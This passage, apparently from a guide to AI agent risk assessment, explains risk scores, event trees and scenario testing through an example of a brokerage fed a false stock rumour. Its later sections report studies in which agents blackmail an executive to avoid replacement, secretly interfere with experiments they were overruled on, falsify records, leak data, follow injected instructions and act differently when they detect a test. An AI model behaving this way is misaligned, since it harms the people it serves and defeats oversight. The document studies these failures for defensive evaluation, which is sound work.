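A numerical score looks more exact than a colour, but it can have the same problems. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built an agent that monitors a computer network and scored ten threats to it with the formula

$$R = P \times I \times E$$

where $P$ is likelihood, $I$ is impact and $E$ is how easily an attacker could exploit the weakness. Each is 1 for low, 2 for medium or 3 for high. Flooding the agent with data scored 27, the maximum, and a test confirmed that heavy traffic slowed the agent down. Tampering with its memory scored 12.

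Multiplying the ratings assumes that "high" is exactly three times "low", which nobody has measured. Manipulating the agent's goals was rated high, high and low, for a score of 9, while tampering with its memory was rated medium, high and medium, for 12. If "high" counted as 5 instead of 3, the scores would be 25 and 20, and the two threats would change places in the ranking. Likelihood and exploitability also overlap because attackers are more likely to try something easy, so the formula partly counts the same thing twice.

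OWASP has a more elaborate method, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8. It starts with a flaw's score under CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws from 0 to 10, and adds to it if the agent's abilities could make the flaw more harmful:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M$$

Here $B$ is the CVSS score. $F$ is the sum of the scores for ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its tools and whether its memory lasts between sessions. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1. $T$ runs from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one that attackers already exploit. $M$ is 1 if safeguards are weak or missing and falls to 0.67 if they are strong.

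In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public relations agent relies on. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, the agent's features total 7.5, $T$ is 0.97 and there are no effective safeguards. The result is

$$5.8 + 4.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.97 \approx 8.9,$$

which raises the flaw from "medium" to "high".

The gap between the two scores suggests where to act. In another example, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. Most of the final score comes from the agent's features, so OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than focusing on the underlying flaw. A firm might shorten the agent's memory or reduce its autonomy.

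AIVSS is less useful for ranking. OWASP's ten examples all score between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven are "critical". OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same band as equal, which leaves those seven tied. The examples assume no effective safeguards, so scores in a real firm would probably vary more. OWASP also warns that the gap between 5 and 6 need not mean the same as the gap between 9 and 10, and tells users not to average scores. It is working on decision trees that would turn the scores into specific actions.

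The false post fits this system badly because CVSS rates software flaws, and no software malfunctions when the research agent treats the post as true. An AIVSS score also doesn't include an estimate of how often an incident will happen or how much money it will cost.

### Asking experts

OWASP ranks its ten core risks by how severe experts judged them to be, with tool misuse at the top. Polling experts is quick and draws on experience that nobody has written down. But people tend to vote for threats they have heard about, and their rankings can differ from counts of recorded incidents. A vote also doesn't record the experts' reasons, so a firm cannot tell whether they had a system like its own in mind.

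In structured elicitation, experts give numerical estimates and explain their reasoning. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used a procedure called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert privately gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and said how confident they were that the true value lay within the range. The experts then compared their reasoning in a workshop and made a second set of estimates alone.

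The private first round keeps the first speaker from anchoring everyone else. The discussion can then expose mistakes, such as when one expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value on the page, apparently without taking that value into account. Experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Someone whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between the guess's distance from the others and the width of the range ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

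The procedure takes a lot of time. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates per round for a single scenario. The brokerage could run a small version in which five colleagues estimate three or four numbers.

### An event tree for the false post

An event tree gives those colleagues specific numbers to estimate. It starts with a triggering event and branches at each step, depending on whether the chain of events continues or stops. The brokerage's insurer would welcome the result. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a strong push, particularly from cyber insurers, to express risk in money, and argues that a coherent scenario has to come first.

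The brokerage estimates the risk from its existing scenario as it stood before the daily limit on purchases, to see how much the limit reduces it. The team expects 20 attempts a year to plant a false rumour about a share that the firm might buy. It puts the loss from a successful attempt at $2 million. This is far more than the £50,000 that clients lost in the Tarn story, because the team assumes a larger fraud and adds compensation, a fine and lost business.

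| Step | Chance that it happens | Attempts that stop here | Attempts that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research agent records the rumour with a high score | 0.3 | 14 | 6 |
| The trading agent proposes enough purchases to move the price | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| The firm's checks let the orders through | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The expected number of losses is

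$$20 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6 \text{ a year},$$

or about one every 20 months. At $2 million each, the expected loss is $1.2 million a year.

Nobody at the firm knows the three probabilities well, and small errors in them multiply. The table shows the result if the true values are all half or all double the estimates.

| | Probabilities | Losses a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
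| All halved | 0.15, 0.25, 0.1 | 0.075 | $150,000 |
| Best guess | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.6 | $1.2 million |
| All doubled | 0.6, 1.0, 0.4 | 4.8 | $9.6 million |

The highest figure is 64 times the lowest because each of the three steps contributes a factor of four ($4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$). This range doesn't yet include uncertainty about the 20 attempts or the $2 million.

Errors can also cancel out. If each true value is equally likely to be half or double the estimate, and the errors are independent, the expected loss will be within a factor of two of $1.2 million three times out of four. The errors probably aren't independent, though, because a person who trusts the agents too much will probably set all three probabilities too low. Murray and colleagues deal with this by taking all the figures for each simulated result from the same expert, so that an optimist's estimates stay together.

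The firm can also compare the range with its own history. If such losses happened independently and averaged 4.8 a year, the chance of a year without any would be $e^{-4.8}$, or about 0.8%. One year without a loss would be strong evidence against the highest figure, provided that the firm would have noticed a loss. At 0.6 losses a year, 55% of years would have none, so the firm would learn little about the best guess from one such year.

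Even with a wide range, the tree can help with decisions. Suppose the daily limit makes bad orders 90% less likely to get through. The expected loss then also falls by 90%, whatever the other numbers are. That saves $1.08 million a year on the best guess and $135,000 on the lowest estimate. If the limit costs the firm less than $135,000 a year in missed trades, it is worth having even if the lowest estimate is right.

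### Quantitative models of AI risk

SaferAI's researchers have built much larger versions of this calculation for cyber attacks that use AI. They multiply the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. To choose them, they combined types of attacker, target and method, then removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates. They favoured attacks that were already common and kept only those in which they expected AI to make a difference. This makes the models easier to base on data but likely to miss new kinds of attack, which the researchers say would need a different approach.

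For each scenario, the researchers first used past data to estimate the risk without AI. They then estimated how each number in that calculation would change if attackers had a model that could solve certain tasks from two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each estimated range, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. The result is a distribution of possible annual losses.

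The nine human experts estimated these changes for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the rest, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five different experts. With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the two decreases partly to the language model, which gave narrower ranges than the starting data and so cut off some of the largest losses. AI models have improved considerably since October 2025, so the figures for "current" AI are out of date.

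In the ransomware scenario, the probabilities given by the people and the language model differed by less than 6% on average. But the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they did, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences made the human estimates of the total increase in risk more than ten times higher in some cases. Unlike a probability, a number of attackers is not capped at 1. The brokerage should therefore examine its 20 attempts and its $2 million at least as carefully as its three probabilities.

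Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their models also leave out how defenders would respond, although companies would presumably improve their security after a wave of successful attacks.

In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, one reader argues that describing a new AI model to experts and asking them for the total annual damage would be more accurate than breaking the problem into steps. Experts could then allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as more criminals attempting an attack because it is profitable. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each of them may be imagining a different scenario. It also cites older research in favour of detailed questions, but concedes that multiplying the answers could cancel out the benefit.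 SaferAI hopes to try both methods. The brokerage can do so now by asking colleagues for the total before showing them the tree. If their total is far from the tree's, either the tree leaves something out or the colleagues have forgotten a safeguard.

SaferAI's best argument for using imperfect risk estimates comes from nuclear power. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published its first large study of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the estimates, and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that much of the risk came from seemingly minor events rather than the dramatic failures that had worried regulators. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 developed from such minor events. Although the study's totals were doubtful, it was useful because it stated its assumptions and showed which kinds of failure contributed most to the risk.

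A risk estimate with a wide range can also be used in a rule about when to act. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's approach to biological weapons and proposes triggers based on a percentile of the estimate. For example, a developer might have to act once there was a 10% chance that the risk exceeded a set limit. Under such a rule, greater uncertainty about large losses would be a reason for more caution.

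### Rare catastrophes

Expected loss is least helpful for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose the false press release sets off a crash far beyond Tarn, in which investors lose $50 billion. The expected annual loss is $50,000 if the chance each year is one in a million, and $5 million if it is one in 10,000. The crash ranks either far below the false post or well above it, depending on which probability is right, and the brokerage has no records to show which is. The ranking also depends on whose losses count, since people outside the firm would lose almost all of the $50 billion.

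Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to estimate extreme events intuitively. They suggest modelling such events separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount. That probability is easier to act on than the average harm, but it is still a guess when the disaster has no precedent.

An alternative is a severity threshold, under which any believable scenario above a certain level of harm gets attention, however unlikely it seems. Aviation combines such a threshold with a limit on probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that US rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Developers of AI agents have nothing comparable to the decades of flight records available to aircraft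 makers.

The brokerage could adopt a simpler rule that any scenario that could bankrupt the firm or disrupt the wider market must have at least one safeguard that works even if all three agents are wrong. But a writer can push any scenario over a severity threshold by imagining a worse ending, so the team should check the steps leading to that ending as carefully as the rest of the scenario.

### The scenarios that AI developers choose

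Developers of the most capable AI models also use severity to help choose scenarios. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Part of it covers "systemic" risks, or large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers must also look for others.

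Developers who sign the code agree to write appropriate scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and to decide how many they need and how detailed to make them. They must then use the scenarios to model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. The code accepts estimates in words or numbers, including in a risk matrix, so a developer can meet this requirement with the kind of grid that Cox criticised.

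Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for regular Risk Reports, including what they cover and how outsiders review them. Anthropic focused the first report, published in February 2026, on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" and did not try to rank every possible harm.

The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about it, the report introduces three threat models of catastrophic risk:

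- misalignment in high-stakes settings, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend;
- AI that automates research and development;
- the production of chemical and biological weapons.

The post adds that this list is not exhaustive and that Anthropic sets out the misalignment model more formally than the other two.

Starting with catastrophes makes sense for a company whose models reach millions of people, because one disaster could outweigh many small losses. It also makes a Risk Report a poor guide for a customer. Those three categories don't cover a planted rumour or a badly allocated share order, so a small brokerage that runs its agents on an Anthropic model would still have to rank its own scenarios.

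### Cheap safeguards and useful tests

The brokerage doesn't always need to rank scenarios before it acts. The gateway rule from the STPA analysis, which rejects any order without a matching approval, might take a developer a few days to program. It would also stop many orders from a thief with a copied key. The rule takes so little work that the firm should adopt it before agreeing on how likely such orders are.

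Expensive safeguards need better evidence than cheap ones. Suppose the firm is considering paying staff $400,000 a year to check every purchase of shares in small companies, instead of using the daily limit. If the checks stopped nearly all the losses from false posts, they would be worth the cost at the best guess of $1.2 million, but not at the lowest estimate of $150,000. A test that narrowed this range could therefore change the decision. The same test would be less useful for deciding on the daily limit if the limit is cheap enough to be worthwhile even at the lowest estimate.

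The tree also helps the brokerage decide what to test. Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty, and therefore the most informative evaluations. The brokerage could give its research agent a few hundred invented rumours and count how many the agent recorded with a high score. If this narrowed the first probability to between 0.25 and 0.35, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would shrink from a factor of 64 to about 22. The brokerage would still have to guess how many fraudsters will try.

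## Testing whether a scenario can happen

Giving the research agent a few hundred rumours would measure only the first step of the false-post scenario. To find out whether the whole chain can happen, the brokerage has to set up the scenario and run all three agents.

### The false post as a test

A scenario becomes a test once the team has specified the environment, the agents' permissions, the trigger and the outcome that counts as harm. The team then runs the test many times and compares the results with those from a control that is identical except for the missing trigger.

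| Part of the test | The false post |
|---|---|
| Environment | Copies of the three agents, connected to a simulated exchange where Tarn costs 40p and investors trade £60,000 worth a day |
| Permissions | The same tools and accounts as in the live system, except that the gateway key works only on the simulated exchange |
| Trigger | Three posts about a bid at 80p, mixed into an ordinary Monday's posts |
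| Harmful outcome | Approved purchases of Tarn exceed £60,000 within two days |
| Control | The same Monday without the three posts |

The firm should put the posts into its own copy of the feed, because publishing a false rumour about a real share could itself be market manipulation. It also has to restore the notebook before each run, because a false note from one run could affect the next.

The number of runs matters because an agent may act differently each time. In the brokerage's event tree, the three steps have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so about 3 attempts in 100 should succeed. If that is right, a test of 20 runs has about a 54% chance of showing no harm ($0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$). With 100 runs, the chance falls to about 5%.

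Suppose the firm does 100 runs with the rumour and 100 without, and sees three harmful outcomes, all with the rumour. This is weak evidence that the posts caused the harm, because if they made no difference, all three would still fall in the rumour runs about one time in eight. A second control, in which the company itself announces a genuine bid, is also useful because it shows whether the agent has become useless by ignoring real news as well as rumours, even if it looks safe.

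The team should also separate runs in which an agent refuses from runs in which it tries and fails. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) let recent models control a simulated robot arm and gave them 36 tasks that could end in harm, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, 26 tasks ended in harm. In the other ten, the model tried and failed rather than refusing, so someone counting only harmful outcomes could have mistaken these failures for caution. At high effort, the share of tasks that ended in harm rose to 94%.

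### Following an attack through a workflow

Each probability in the event tree concerns a different step, so a test that records only the final purchases wastes information. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes a report. They measured several steps in every run.

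A threat snapshot is a test definition that specifies where hostile text enters the system, what the attacker wants, where to measure the effect, and how to score it from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success). It leaves out the attack text, so testers can reuse the snapshot with new attacks.

The researchers wrote 22 snapshots, paired each with 21 attacks, and ran each of the 462 combinations five times, for 2,310 runs. In each run they scored the assistant's work at three points: after it summarised its sources, after it revised the summary, and after it finished the report. That gives 6,930 measurements, but this total overstates the size of the study, because the three scores from a run follow the same piece of work and the five runs of each combination repeat the same attack.

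The results depended on where the attack came from. When the researchers hid it in material that the assistant retrieved, the average score fell from 0.38 at the first point to 0.17 in the final report, and each of the two later steps cut the remaining score by about a third. When the user made the harmful request, the score rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. Revision probably removes material that doesn't fit the user's question, so it wouldn't remove harmful content that the user asked for.

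The first result is only partly reassuring for the brokerage, which would receive a false post as retrieved material. Many of those attacks tried to insert something out of place, such as an unrelated link, whereas a takeover rumour fits naturally into a note about a company. In one snapshot, the attack planted false figures in a financial report. It succeeded completely at least once, as did the attacks in 18 of the other 21 snapshots.

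Ghosh and colleagues also used snapshots to check a safeguard. They added an instruction to the assistant's last step to leave out links and text unrelated to the topic, then repeated four snapshots. Scores fell by about half, but each snapshot still produced at least one complete success. The researchers didn't measure whether the reports got worse. The brokerage's second control is meant to check this.

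A language model did much of the scoring. On 99 final reports, it gave the same score as a person 76.8% of the time and came within half a point 98% of the time. When it disagreed, it more often scored too low, so the attacks may have worked slightly better than the averages suggest. The brokerage can avoid this problem for its main outcome because the order log records how much Tarn the firm bought.

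The brokerage could also copy the researchers' method of putting hostile text directly into the search results instead of planting a document and hoping the assistant would find it. If the research agent records the rumour in 30 of 100 runs, the trading agent can act on it in only those 30, and the firm's checks may have orders to stop in perhaps 15. Writing a false note straight into the notebook would test the trading agent in all 100 runs. The note has to resemble one the research agent would really write, or the firm will learn little about the full chain.

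Ghosh and colleagues tested only deliberate attacks, on an assistant that follows a fixed sequence of steps. Their findings about how risk varied along that sequence may not apply to an agent that chooses its own steps.

### Two weeks with live agents

A snapshot can test only a scenario that someone has already thought of. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026; not the review of attacks with the same title) describes a more open test. Six agents had email accounts, long-term memory, access to shared chat servers and broad control over their own virtual machines. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and also tried to break them.

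The paper describes eleven cases, nearly all of them failures. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner, and most of the emails were unrelated to that person. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email. The first agent also disabled its own email program to protect a secret and reported that the secret was gone, although the message containing it was still on the email provider's server.

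Some failures needed more than one agent. In one case, an agent saved a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit. The outsider later added harmful instructions, which the agent at first followed about half the time. It removed people from the chat server and tried to persuade another agent to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being told to. The brokerage would face a similar problem, which its earlier scenarios left out, if its notebook linked to an outside page that changed after the research agent had read it.

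In another case, a researcher posed as an agent's owner and told the agent to spread a false accusation against a named person. It emailed everyone on its mailing list, and recipients were asking about the message within minutes. A rumour could spread between firms' agents in the same way.

Agents also protected one another, with mixed results. One warned another that a researcher's requests looked suspicious, and the second promised to refuse them in future, but the researchers found no record of the promise in its memory. In another test, two agents correctly rejected an email from someone who claimed that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by sending a question to one of those accounts, then treated each other's agreement as confirmation. The brokerage's compliance agent could make the same mistake if it checked a rumour against a notebook entry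 based on that same rumour.

Even informal tests need a comparison, as one incident shows. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner shut one down. A person turned out to have been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers told two agents to keep replying to each other, the exchange lasted about an hour before the agents ended it themselves.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, without estimating how common they are. They didn't document every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their cases. They also didn't follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. A firm that followed this advice would have prevented some of these failures, but the advice wouldn't protect a research agent whose job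 is to read strangers' posts.

### The blackmail experiments and later models

The best-known tests of a misaligned goal come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one, an AI agent managing email at a fictional company learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the agent that afternoon. Nobody tells the agent to do anything harmful.

The researchers ran each of 16 models 100 times in each version of the scenario. In the main version, the agent faced replacement and its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the agent faced replacement but had no goal conflict, the rate was 86% for Claude Opus 4 and about zero for GPT-4.1. In the control case, which had neither condition, no model blackmailed anyone, so access to a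 secret was not enough to cause blackmail.

Those models are now old, and Anthropic has trained its newer ones to avoid this behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing so. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Adding examples of good ethical reasoning brought it down to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, worked just as well and improved behaviour more on a wider assessment.

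The comparison also shows that a test can become less useful once a model has been trained on similar scenarios. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The brokerage could make a similar mistake by rewriting the research agent's instructions until the agent ignored the Tarn rumour. It should reserve some rumours about other companies for the final check.

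In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, a research agent had objected to an experiment, but its team approved it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. Ten other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, though all ten sometimes interfered openly without permission. In another scenario, a company founder wanted to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

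If a model never fails in 20 runs, the researchers' 95% confidence interval for its failure rate still runs from 0% to about 16%. They say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not to rank the models. They had also refined the scenarios against particular models, so another model's low failure rate may only mean that nobody had searched for a version of the scenario that would make it fail.

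### What a positive result shows

If the brokerage's agents buy too much Tarn in even one test run, the firm knows that its safeguards don't rule out the chain of events with its present model, instructions and permissions. If this happens in several runs but never in the control, the firm also has evidence about the cause.

The result doesn't show how often the harm will occur in practice. For one set of conditions,

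$$P(\text{harm by this route}) = P(\text{conditions}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{conditions}).$$

A test estimates only the last term, the failure rate once the circumstances arise. If the circumstances of the blackmail scenario arose in one deployment in a million, even a 96% failure rate would produce less than one case per million deployments. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the results and didn't expect the behaviour to be common. The brokerage still lacks a figure for how many fraudsters will try.

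Even the last term can mislead when researchers have searched for a failure. Anthropic repeatedly adjusted its scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting percentage is the failure rate in a situation chosen because it causes trouble. To estimate an ordinary failure rate, the brokerage would need a sample of rumours chosen before anyone saw how the agents responded to them.

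A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, since a slightly different attempt might succeed. In the live study, several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. The agent recognised the impostor in a channel where they had already spoken but believed the same person in a new one.

### Artificial situations

Critics can fairly say that the blackmail scenario pushes a model towards blackmail. The emails imply that persuasion has failed and that nobody else can intervene in time. Anthropic acknowledges that real agents usually have more options. It also says that placing the important facts so close together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model uses the affair because details in a story usually matter to the plot.

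The control partly answers this objection, because its emails also mentioned the affair and no model used it for blackmail. But a control cannot show that the situation is realistic, so researchers also need to vary the details. In a related test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals. The model leaked confidential documents with all eight, but the rate ranged from 2% to 84% depending on the wording of the goal.

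Another remedy is to move the test closer to real use. Sun and Zhang repeated five of their tasks on a physical robot arm to check that unsafe behaviour in the simulation could also occur there. They ran each task once, which can show that a behaviour is possible but gives almost no information about how often it happens. The brokerage could replay an ordinary month of news with the rumour placed among thousands of other posts, and vary the company, the price and the wording.

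### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was real. Over 500 runs, it said it was in a test 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4%. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called tests. This suggests that tests can understate the danger, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its behaviour.

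The effect was less clear in the scenario about the disputed experiment, where Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the internal signs of test awareness raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, so the model seems to have behaved well in the original test partly because it recognised the test. A firm that rents a model from a supplier usually can't run this kind of experiment, but it can remove obvious clues, such as a simulated stock exchange where only one share's price changes, and treat a perfect score with some caution.

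The model that grades a test can also introduce errors. Lynch and colleagues showed language models transcripts in which an agent had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the agent had complied. When told that a "non-compliant" label would help train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, the error rate fell to 16.7%. With a stricter definition of compliance, the model gave far fewer wrong labels but often declined to label the transcript. If the brokerage uses a model as a judge, it should define the outcome exactly, leave the grade's consequences out of the prompt and have a person check a sample.

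### Model weaknesses and company losses

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) argue in *MATRA* that tests tend to concentrate on weaknesses in the model, but a firm suffers harm only when a failure passes through its software and reaches something valuable. Their method first assesses how bad it would be for the firm to lose each of its assets, then uses attack trees to trace how each loss could happen.

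In their main example, a software developer uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails, and a malicious customer tries to steal other customers' data. The attack has to achieve two objectives: redirect the assistant and get the data out. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood $\ell_{ij}$ that route $j$ achieves objective $i$, and combine the ratings as

$$L = \min_i \max_j \ell_{ij}.$$

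In words, the attacker takes the easiest route to each objective, and the harder objective limits the whole attack.

Blocking network access for the assistant's commands left the risk at 9, or "very high", because data could still leave by email or in a chat message. Restricting email recipients and cleaning the links in the assistant's replies reduced it to 3, or "moderate". The assistant was still just as likely to follow the customer's hidden instructions, so a test that measured only that would not have shown the improvement.

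The complaint applies less to scenario tests that cover the whole system. Ghosh and colleagues followed attacks through a complete workflow, but they scored the text of a report, not what anyone lost by relying on it. A firm can go further and define the harmful outcome as the loss itself. Van hamme and colleagues base their likelihoods on expert judgement and suggest that data from deliberate attacks could improve the ratings. A firm can use their method to choose which losses to test for, then replace some of the guesses with test results.

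For the false post, the brokerage should record both how often the research agent treats the rumour as true and how much money the clients lose. With the daily limit on purchases, the agent might still treat the rumour as true in 30 runs out of 100. But the limit would hold purchases of Tarn shares to £12,000 over the two days, compared with £250,000 in the original scenario, so the clients could lose at most £12,000.

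## How much of what can go wrong an exercise finds

Tests like these cover only the failures that someone has thought of. To find out how much people and tools overlook, researchers compare the threats each person or tool lists with a reference list for the same system.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a specialist spends a month studying the brokerage's agents and draws up a reference list of 40 real threats. The firm's own team has listed 25, of which 20 match the specialist's list. The other five describe things that could not happen, such as an attack on a tool that no agent has.

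Precision is the share of the listed threats that are real, and recall is the share of the real threats that the team listed:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{20}{25} = 80\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{20}{40} = 50\%$$

Recall usually matters more than precision, because a missed threat may cost clients money, whereas a wrong entry wastes some of the team's time. But a team could raise its recall by listing everything it can think of, which would make the real threats hard to find, so neither recall nor precision is very informative alone.

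Precision and recall also depend on the reference list. If the team finds a real threat that the specialist overlooked, the comparison counts it as a mistake. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* describes a case where language models analysed 24 systems with 745 known threats and suggested some plausible threats that were not among the 745. A threat that both the team and the specialist overlooked doesn't count, which makes recall look better than it is.

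### Students using STRIDE

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) measured how well 57 master's students in computer science could apply STRIDE, the method built on six kinds of threat. After a course on the method, the students analysed an online publishing system for newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation and Microsoft's checklists of specific threats for each part of their diagram.

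In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. Two of the researchers judged every threat the teams reported. They also counted the checklist entries that applied to the system but for which a team gave no example.

On average, a team found 21 correct threats, reported 5 wrong ones and missed 39. Average precision was 81% and average recall was 36%. The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. Results differed widely between teams, as four of the ten show.

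| Team | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 52 | 53% | 13% |
| 1 | 18 | 3 | 44 | 86% | 29% |
| 6 | 38 | 5 | 22 | 88% | 63% |
| 9 | 53 | 15 | 2 | 78% | 96% |

Team 9 raised the average considerably. The median team found only about a quarter of the threats.

Most teams missed most of the threats on the reference list, even though the list came from the same checklists that the students were using. Threats that the checklists left out didn't count, so recall measured against everything that could go wrong with the system would probably have been even lower.

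The number of correct threats a team found had no clear relationship to the hours it spent. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and in discussions at the final exams they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them, perhaps because they understood the task better or because a thorough search feels harder.

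In the two categories with the most missed threats, Scandariato and colleagues found no threat that the teams consistently forgot. They suspected that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the students. If different teams miss different threats, pooling their lists should help. If two teams each find 36% of the threats and their omissions are independent, together they would find $1 - 0.64^2 \approx 59\%$. Three such teams would find 74%. Real teams miss some of the same threats, so the gain would be smaller.

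In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had logins and access controls. Their diagrams were more than three times as large. They found 0.5 correct threats per hour, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 31%. With only four teams, this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect better results on a more developed system.

A team can miss two-thirds of the threats and still come away with a much better design. The third-year students had written security requirements before using STRIDE, and every team had assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, the teams asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and a way for customers to check that they were dealing with the real system.

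Other comparisons of methods are harder to interpret. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports similar results for a version of STRIDE that examines each diagram element in turn, but says the conditions differed too much for a direct comparison. Scandariato and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 63 students seemed to find more threats with attack trees than by writing out ways to misuse each function. That experiment didn't test whether the threats were correct, so the longer lists may not have been better.

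### The car that would not start

The students' confidence fits an older result from psychology. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on whether people notice gaps in a fault tree, a diagram with a failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. They also describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

The failure was a car that would not start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Each branch listed specific causes. The battery branch, for example, included lights left on. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems".

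One group of college students saw the full tree. For two other groups, the researchers removed three of the six main branches without indicating that anything was missing. They warned every group that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The students then estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged to each branch they saw.

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
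|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "other" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

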